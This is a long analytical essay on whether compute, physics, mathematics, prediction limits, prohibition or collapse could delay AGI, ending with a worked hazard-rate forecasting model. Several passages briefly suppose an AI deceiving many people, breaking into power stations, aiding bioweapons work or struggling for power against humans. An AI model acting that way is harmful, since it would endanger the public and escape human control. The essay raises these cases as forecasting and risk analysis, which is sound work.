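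The researchers based their electricity estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. They expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler number formats to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

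They concluded that such a run would probably be feasible, with electricity the first limit and chips the second. Electricity is probably the easier of the two to expand. The United States added 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, and even in 2030 power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips it ran. But a transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and new power plants had recently been waiting five years for a grid connection. Chip production depends on a few companies and on two specialised steps, advanced packaging and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory.

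All this concerns technical feasibility. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the chips and buildings would cost. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is more confident. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. AI companies' revenues were tripling each year, and if that continued, they would justify the expense. According to the report, the main things that could slow the trend are investors losing confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power, while the automation of AI research could speed it up.

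Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from 2025, is less optimistic. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Investors like to see whether one expansion pays off before they fund the next, so longer building times slow growth. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Builders can sometimes go much faster, though. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

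### The figures for 2026

The trend has held so far. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

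Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but only for a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would hold about 80% of that supply after five years. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the world's supply.

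Money was also getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from outside. Chip shares then lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Lower share prices make new data centres harder to finance, though they don't stop work on those already under construction. It is too early to see any effect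 in the compute figures.

### A hundredfold increase

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times as much training compute as today's largest run. If the compute used in the largest run multiplies by g each year, the wait is log 100 / log g years.

| Growth per year | What would produce it | Years to a hundredfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | The recent trend in training runs | 3.3 |
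| 2.5-fold | The recent growth in new capacity worldwide | 5.0 |
| 1.49-fold | Flat spending, with chips improving as they have since 2023 | 11.5 |
| 1.3-fold | Flat spending, with chips improving at the longer-run rate | about 17.5 |

If the count starts in December 2026, the capability would arrive in early 2030 at the fastest rate and in 2044 at the slowest. The slowest rate would delay it by about 14 years compared with the fastest, but would not make it any less possible.

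The 1.49 figure comes from Epoch AI, which gives a range of 1.36 to 1.66. The estimate covers only three years. Chips hardly improved until mid-2024, then improved very quickly as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The longer-run rate may be a safer guide to the 2030s. Even that rate isn't guaranteed, because chipmakers pay for better designs out of growing sales.

Vladimir Nesov applied the same reasoning to the whole current boom in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He calculated that the computing speed of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. A system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold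 increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

A commenter objected that a slump would also reduce chipmakers' profit margins and make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that eliminating the margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because this price drop can happen only once. The commenter also expected chip production to keep growing, which would bring total growth to about 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22, still nearly three times as long as the first.

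### Does the chance of AGI fall after 2030?

Patel argues from these figures that compute can't keep growing at its recent rate beyond this decade. Progress after 2030 will then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the easy improvements will already have been made, so he says the chance that AGI arrives in any given year "craters". He sums this up as "this decade or bust", but adds that he only means a lower probability per year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the decade, he thinks the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

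Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, so the chance of reaching that amount in a given year depends on how much developers increase compute that year. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase has a 5% chance of being enough. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years, and the yearly chance is about 3%. If compute grows 1.3-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes almost nine years, and the yearly chance drops to about 0.6%.

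But better algorithms also contribute to AI progress. If they kept making compute three times as effective every year, regardless of chip supply, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year during the boom and about fourfold a year after it. The yearly chance would then fall by less than half, from 5.4% to 3.0%. If algorithmic progress instead slowed in proportion to compute, the chance would fall by four fifths. Patel's conclusion therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on a growing supply of chips.

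The drop would probably be gradual and come somewhat after 2030. Another commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that developers take time to learn to use larger systems well, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not clearly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

### If algorithms depend entirely on chips

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts progress in the pessimistic case. It measures progress by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

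In their model, the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. The multiplier grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much those experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that laboratories keep splitting their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions. Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so under these assumptions their growth rates are proportional, and if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

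They then used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending, under which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that scenario, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

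As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model requires, but there was some sign of flattening at the highest levels of compute. If the flattening is real, the delays are much longer. AI would become able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

The model contains no researchers, human or artificial, so it rules out an intelligence explosion by assumption. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter more, because their number can grow much faster than a company's staff. METR's finding that AI assistance has probably sped up Anthropic's progress fits badly with a model in which only compute counts. METR's original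 paper on the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

### The case for twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects compute to hold AI back for longer. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate was about 20 years until AI could do all the work that people now do remotely, with a 30% chance that this would happen within ten years.

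He begins with revenue. People worldwide earn perhaps $20 trillion a year from remote work, and Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. But fast growth usually fades. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

The other half of his case concerns the chips needed to run AI after training. He assumes that replacing remote workers will at first take about as much computation as their brains perform. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, all human brains together perform a little under 10²⁵. If chips keep improving at the present rate for another 20 years, $10 trillion a year would then buy about ten times that. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had a combined capacity of 4 × 10²¹ operations a second.

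Revenue figures since then are evidence against his view. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But one company's growth doesn't settle the matter, and internet revenues also seemed certain to keep growing in 1999.

The larger problem with applying Erdil's forecast to dangerous AI is that it concerns the automation of an entire sector of the economy. Replacing every remote worker would take an enormous number of chips, but an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon might need very few. A shortage of chips for running AI could therefore delay its economic effects for decades after dangerous capabilities had arrived. Erdil's estimate is relevant to when those capabilities arrive mainly because of his view that AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. He gives only about a 10% chance that within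 a decade algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for several months without much growth in compute.

### Algorithms that need large computers

The usual reply is that better algorithms can take the place of chips. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the compute lets researchers run many kinds of experiment twice as often on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of compute would not prevent progress from accelerating.

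Erdil's strongest objection to this is that many of the most important improvements seem to work only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If real improvements behave this way, part of what researchers have recorded as algorithmic progress came from having more chips, and they would lose that part if compute stopped growing.

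Davidson accepts the objection and tries to estimate how much it matters. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But a test of progress without new chips should run the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

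In this example, algorithms would improve about three quarters as fast if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the real effect is also small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in between. But his numbers are made up, and he asks companies to publish the real ones. A long slowdown could also hold back algorithms more than this test would show, because the test measures only improvements that researchers have already found. With smaller experiments, they might never notice an idea that helps at 10³⁰ FLOP.

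If better algorithms didn't help at all and spending stayed flat, progress would depend on how long chips could keep improving. If chips improved 1.3-fold a year, developers would need a little over a century to reach Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate of the compute needed to repeat the work of evolution. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, which would take 15 years at that rate. Whether chips could keep improving for the rest of the century depends more on physics than on money.

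## Limits that could hold for millennia

Shortages of text, ideas, chips or money might delay dangerous AI until late in this century. Preventing it for a thousand years would take a different kind of obstacle. Physics or mathematics might rule it out, human thought might involve something no machine can copy, the world might be too unpredictable for a clever machine to do much harm, or people might stop building AI and never start again. The limit would also have to lie below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. The speed of light, for example, limits how fast a car can go but doesn't keep it from reaching deadly speeds.

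### The energy cost of computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. The amount follows from a simple thought experiment. Imagine a box that contains one gas molecule and has a partition down the middle. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. To erase this bit, an engineer has to get the molecule into the left half wherever it started. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until the space has halved. A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up this pressure over the change in volume gives the work:

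W = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. This minimum applies to any device, because erasure turns two possible states into one. That lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much.

Present chips use far more energy than this. Nearly all of them use a technology called CMOS, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it could become. A CMOS chip spends most of its energy on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor running at Landauer's bound would be unreliable, so a practical one needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much energy, and even a simple 4-bit multiplication switches about 30 transistors. Including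 the energy to charge the wires, Ho and colleagues estimated a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction. That maximum is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100.

Other technologies might get closer to Landauer's bound. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that an 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, because it takes in two numbers and returns one, or about ten bits with the intermediate steps. The bound would then allow 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

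Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs per second. If it performs 10¹⁵, as Erdil assumes, and uses 12 watts, it performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

| | Low-precision operations per joule | Relative to the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 0.3 |
| Human brain | 8 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Estimated ceiling for CMOS | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 60 |
| Landauer's bound | 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 360,000 |

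If the brain performs a hundred times as many operations, it is more efficient than CMOS chips are ever likely to be, though still thousands of times less efficient than Landauer's bound allows. But a machine doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain, because it can use more power. A data centre that put a gigawatt into H100s would perform as many operations as about 20 million brains.

The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, CMOS would reach its ceiling in the early 2040s, and whatever replaced it would reach Landauer's bound around 2080. So physics may well end these gains within the century, but at an efficiency far above the brain's. But Landauer's bound applies only to computations that discard information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a reversible computation, whose inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs, has no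 known fundamental minimum energy use. Engineers would need very different hardware to exploit this, and Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate.

Energy could become a lasting limit if the only way to create intelligence were to repeat evolution by brute force. On the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, that would take about 3 × 10³⁸ operations. CMOS chips at their ceiling would use about as much energy for this as the world now consumes in a century, while computers at Landauer's bound would use six days' worth. The highest estimate is 10¹³ times larger, and even at Landauer's bound it would require all the sunlight that reaches the Earth for some 20 million years. For physics to prevent AI for millennia, the high estimate would have to be right, reversible computing would have to fail, and there would have to be no substantial shortcut. The last condition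 looks doubtful, since developers have produced systems that write code and prove theorems with training runs of about 10²⁶ operations.

### A proof about learning from data

More efficient chips would be little use if learning to think were one of those mathematical problems that become too hard for any computer as they grow. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that it is. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists, but say nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic time.

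They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect perfect samples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of limited length that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance. Let s be a situation described in n bits, B the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ the behaviours that people might show in situation s. The program A has to satisfy

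Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where ε(n) can be small but can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's problem isn't tractable, by connecting it to a puzzle. The solver gets samples, each a string of bits with a label, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to say which. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

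Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Somebody could feed it the samples from the puzzle, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the program it produced on new samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, one almost certainly doesn't. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly, which nearly all experts believe is impossible.

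This argument has a gap because the puzzle's samples need not look anything like human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method could fail on most such patterns and still learn human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people playing chess nearly always make legal moves.

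Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would also rule out things computers already do. The mathematics doesn't change if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. What it establishes is that no method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew.

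To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour in precise mathematical terms and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with built-in assumptions that suit a learner to its task, as the design of some networks suits them to images. People can carry out complicated algorithms, such as ciphers, whose output no learner could predict, but this doesn't show that machines are worse than humans at anything, because another person couldn't predict the output without the secret key either. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as published, though he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

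### Whether the refutation of October 2026 matters

The proof also relies on an unproved assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. BPP is the class that a computer using random numbers can solve quickly with a small chance of error, and it appears here because Hirahara's result uses random choices. The assumption implies the conjecture P ≠ NP, and most experts think the two are equivalent.

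The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives informal reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people have failed to find a fast method for problems like 3-SAT, and a fast method for one of them would lead to fast methods for every problem in NP.

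The Exponential Time Hypothesis went further and held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a refutation by an internal Claude model. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's method is

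2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

This eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c, but much faster than n³ or any other fixed power of n. The refutation therefore doesn't contradict P ≠ NP or the assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' proof. It does remove one reason to think the time must grow fully exponentially, since NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that.

The refutation makes no practical difference either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. The refutation is mainly a warning about long-term forecasts, since it shows that a mathematical limit experts have used for decades can turn out not to exist.

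Even if van Rooij and colleagues' proof were repaired, it wouldn't rule out dangerous capabilities. It would show that machines trained on human behaviour must differ from people in a great many situations, but an AI doesn't need to behave like a person to break into power stations. Developers can also train it on whether the break-in works, without any human examples. Some other theorems suggest that people may have trouble controlling the AI they build. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists results on the difficulty of containing AI systems and predicting what superhuman ones will do, alongside limits on what machines can learn or prove.

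### Gödel, Dreyfus, and Landgrebe and Smith

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. For a set of rules F, one such statement, G, amounts to "F can't prove this statement". The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems follows some set of rules F, so it can't prove G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. The mathematician is therefore not that machine or, by the same reasoning, any other. Penrose extended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and used it to support his view about quantum processes in the brain.

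The best reply is still the philosopher Hilary Putnam's. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could establish this for rules as complicated as those of a whole mind. Human insight into consistency is unreliable even for much simpler rules. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years on axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

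If Lucas were right, a person could see the truth of some statements that a given machine could never prove. The machine could still be dangerous, because no known way of causing a catastrophe requires it to prove its own Gödel statement.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on having a body and living in a culture, which let people see what matters in a situation without consulting rules. A programmer who tries to write this skill down as rules also needs rules for when to apply them, then more rules for applying those, and so on. Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, which consisted of explicit rules and struggled with common sense.

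Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write rules for them. Dreyfus accepted that much of his original argument therefore didn't apply to them, but he then maintained that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and kind of body. He may be right, but this is a reason to expect AI to be unlike us, not weak. A machine with a different sense of what matters could be more dangerous than one that shared ours.

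Landgrebe and Smith base their case on the mathematics of complex systems. A learning algorithm can be trusted only when new cases resemble those in its training data. They argue that human conversation and behaviour never settle into a stable pattern, because people keep changing what they want, what they know and how they use words. No sample of past behaviour, however large, would then represent future behaviour, and no set of equations could make up for this. The AI researcher Walid Saba, in an endorsement of their book, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

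Landgrebe and Smith's premise is plausible, but it isn't enough to establish their conclusion. A changing world guarantees that a model will make some errors, but not that those errors will be large enough to make it useless. English changes every year, yet a model trained on last year's text can still hold a conversation. People also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains work differently from computers, but they would still have to show that this difference limits machines to a low level of ability. The new mathematical results AI produced in 2026 make that harder to show.

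Unlike the other two arguments, this one, if sound, would mean that AI is much less dangerous. A machine that failed whenever people did something new could hardly outwit them in a long struggle for power. It could still help somebody make a biological weapon, because the chemistry of a virus doesn't change when people behave in new ways.

### Prediction and persuasion

AI might become extremely intelligent and still have little power over events, because some things are almost impossible to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring them a million times more precisely would extend it by only about 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in small eddies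 grow faster than errors in large storms.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about human affairs in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that computers far exceed people at tasks such as chess, where speed of calculation is decisive, but think people are already close to the limit at some other tasks because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

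They are cautious about studies that find AI persuasive, because participants usually give up very little. A participant loses nothing by saying at the end of a chat that they now believe a claim, but someone who hands over the keys to a laboratory could lose their career.

A limit on forecasting or persuasion would be unusually relevant because it would lie near the human level instead of far above it. But it would apply to each forecast or conversation separately. Software that deceived only one person in a thousand, as a human fraudster might, would still find a hundred thousand victims if it talked to a hundred million people. It could also pay people for their help, which appeals to their interests instead of working against them. And planners can often manage without long forecasts, as a pilot does when landing in gusts he can't predict by correcting the aircraft's course every second.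 A machine that thinks faster than people could correct its plans more often.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, and argue that society can limit AI's power even as its capability grows. They present their view as a prediction about the foreseeable future, not the next thousand years. They also take misuse seriously and want societies to prepare for it, for example by strengthening computer security. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee and manipulate everything, but it doesn't cover attacks that depend on physics, biology or faulty software, whose outcomes are much easier to predict than those of elections.

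The physical world might still limit what AI can achieve. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would soon produce systems far better than human experts, but questions whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what holds technology back. If slow experiments and construction are the bigger constraint, some dangers would come later, though nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist.

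### Prohibition

Dangerous AI might also never arrive because people decide not to build it. A ban holds only while people enforce it, so it isn't a lasting limit in the strict sense, but it could have the same effect. The case that a ban could work is strongest today, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, the largest data centres are easy to see, and a ban would have to cover only a small number of organisations.

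Enforcing a ban on large training runs would get harder as algorithms improved. A single H100 performs about 10²² operations in a year of realistic use, a ten-thousandth of what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. If researchers kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, then after a little over eight years one H100 could train an equally capable model in a year. If the ban slowed this research to a tenth of its present pace, this would take more than 80 years. A ban meant to last for centuries would therefore have to cover research on algorithms, or ordinary computer chips, as well as large data centres.

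Past prohibitions give little reason to expect one to last for millennia. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal, but nine countries have them. Japan's rulers kept out most foreigners and much foreign technology for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. That policy lasted long enough to be a relevant precedent, but it ended because the rest of the world hadn't adopted it.

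Even a small chance of failure each year adds up. A worldwide ban with a 1% chance of breaking down in any year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. The yearly chance might fall over time if building such AI became taboo, as slavery has in much of the world. But the ban would still have to survive every war and revolution during that time, and people would have to keep fearing a technology none of them had ever seen.

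AI itself might be the most reliable enforcer of a ban on advanced AI. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by AGI could preserve a chosen set of goals for millions of years, because software can copy itself exactly and doesn't age or change its mind. Those goals could include preventing all other advanced AI. But someone would first have to build an AI capable of ruling the world, which the ban is meant to prevent.

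### The collapse of civilisation

A nuclear war, a pandemic or some other disaster could stop AI research without anyone choosing to. To stop it for centuries, the disaster would have to affect nearly the whole world. After the western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to a few tens of thousands, and no city in western Europe matched its earlier size until London did around 1800. But Baghdad and Hangzhou may each have reached a million during that time. If a similar collapse destroyed only the countries that lead in AI today, others could continue the work.

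Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have books, ruins and broken machines to learn from, so they wouldn't have to discover everything again. But earlier generations have burned much of the easiest-to-reach coal and oil, which could slow a second industrial revolution. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

The length of the delay depends mostly on how much people lose. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. If a disaster returned the world to the technology of that year, and people then repeated history at the same speed, they would reach the AI of 2026 after 314 years. If they had to start again from the beginning of farming, they would need more than 10,000 years. Only the second disaster would prevent AI throughout the next millennium, and it would be among the worst events in human history.

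## Turning near-term and long-run limits into probabilities

Nobody knows which obstacles to AGI are real, or how long the real ones will last. A forecaster can still work out what each possibility would imply and weight it by how plausible it seems. The mathematics is the same as in life insurance, where actuaries estimate a person's chance of dying in each coming year and combine those chances to estimate how long the person will live.

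### Hazard rates and survival

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Here the event is the arrival of AGI, so the survival probability S(t) is the chance that AGI has still not arrived after t years. If the yearly chance stays fixed at p, then S(t) = (1 − p)^t. At 10% a year, the chance of no AGI within ten years is 35%. At 2% a year, it is 82%.

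Real hazard rates change as money, ideas and chips come and go. To allow for this, divide the period into very short intervals of length dt. The chance that nothing happens in one interval is 1 − h dt, and multiplying these chances together gives

S(t) = exp(−∫h dt)

where the integral runs from now to year t. It is the area under a graph of the hazard rate, so only the total area matters, not when it builds up. (A yearly chance of 10% corresponds to a continuous rate h of 0.105.)

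Suppose AGI, if not yet built, would have a 2% chance of arriving each year, but a temporary limit holds that chance at zero for the first 20 years. The limit lowers the chance of AGI within those 20 years from 33% to zero, but raises the chance of still having no AGI after a thousand years only from 1.7 in a billion to 2.5 in a billion.

Even if the hazard never reaches zero, AGI may never arrive. If h starts at 0.05 and halves every ten years, the total area never exceeds about 0.72, so there is a 49% chance that AGI never arrives. The hazard could fall like this without any lasting limit, for example if people gradually lost interest in the research. Being confident that AGI will come eventually therefore requires believing that the hazard won't fade in this way.

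### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses. All the numbers are invented.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Yearly chance of AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present methods are enough | 0.5 | 10% |
| AGI needs a missing idea | 0.4 | 2% |
| A lasting limit rules AGI out | 0.1 | 0 |

It would be a mistake to pick the likeliest hypothesis and forget the others. That would give a 65% chance of AGI within ten years and near certainty within a thousand, although the forecaster thinks this hypothesis has only an even chance of being true. The right method is to work out the probability under each hypothesis and take the weighted average. For ten years, that is

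0.5 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.40

The same calculation gives a 75% probability of AGI within 50 years and 90% within a thousand. A thousand years is ample time to develop AGI under the first two hypotheses, so the remaining 10% comes almost entirely from the possibility of a lasting limit.

Now suppose usable training text turns out to be scarcer than people thought, and the forecaster changes the weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The ten-year figure falls to 26% and the 50-year figure to 64%, but the thousand-year figure stays at 90%.

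A shortage of text is a temporary limit, so the third weight doesn't change. But if models with plenty of good data still failed to learn, and the forecaster thought this as likely under a lasting limit as under a missing idea, the third weight should rise too. With the same relative shift between the first two hypotheses, the thousand-year figure would fall to about 84% and the ten-year figure to 24%.

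Suppose the forecaster keeps the original weights and ten years pass without AGI. The forecaster should then shift weight away from the hypotheses that made this outcome less likely. Multiplying each weight by the hypothesis's ten-year survival probability gives 0.174, 0.327 and 0.1. Dividing these by their sum, so that they add up to one, gives new weights of about 0.29, 0.54 and 0.17.

| Situation | Within 10 years | Within 50 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
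| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 40% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| After the bad news about data | 26% | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| After ten years without AGI, counted from then | 29% | 63% | 76% | 83% |

Waiting lowers the thousand-year figure only slightly. Ten years without AGI is strong evidence against the first hypothesis but weak evidence for choosing between the other two, since a missing idea would probably take longer than ten years to find.

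The forecaster's overall chance of AGI in the coming year starts at 5.8%. If AGI does not appear, that chance falls to 4.0% after ten years, 1.3% after 50 and 0.7% after a hundred. It falls because each year without AGI makes the more optimistic hypotheses less credible, even though the rate does not fall under any single hypothesis. A real slowdown, such as the one Patel expects when growth in compute slackens after 2030, would lower the chance further.

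### Three mistakes

People who read a delay as "never" treat bad news about present methods as evidence of a lasting limit. In the example, they would move the lost 0.3 of weight to the third hypothesis instead of the second. Their ten-year probability would be 20% instead of 26%, which hardly anyone would notice in practice, but their thousand-year probability would be badly wrong, at 60% instead of 90%.

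The opposite mistake is to read "eventually" as "soon". Suppose our forecaster accepted the argument from the human brain and concluded that no lasting limit exists. The third weight would drop to zero and the other two would rise in proportion. The thousand-year figure would go from 90% to practically 100%, but the ten-year figure would rise only from 40% to 44%.

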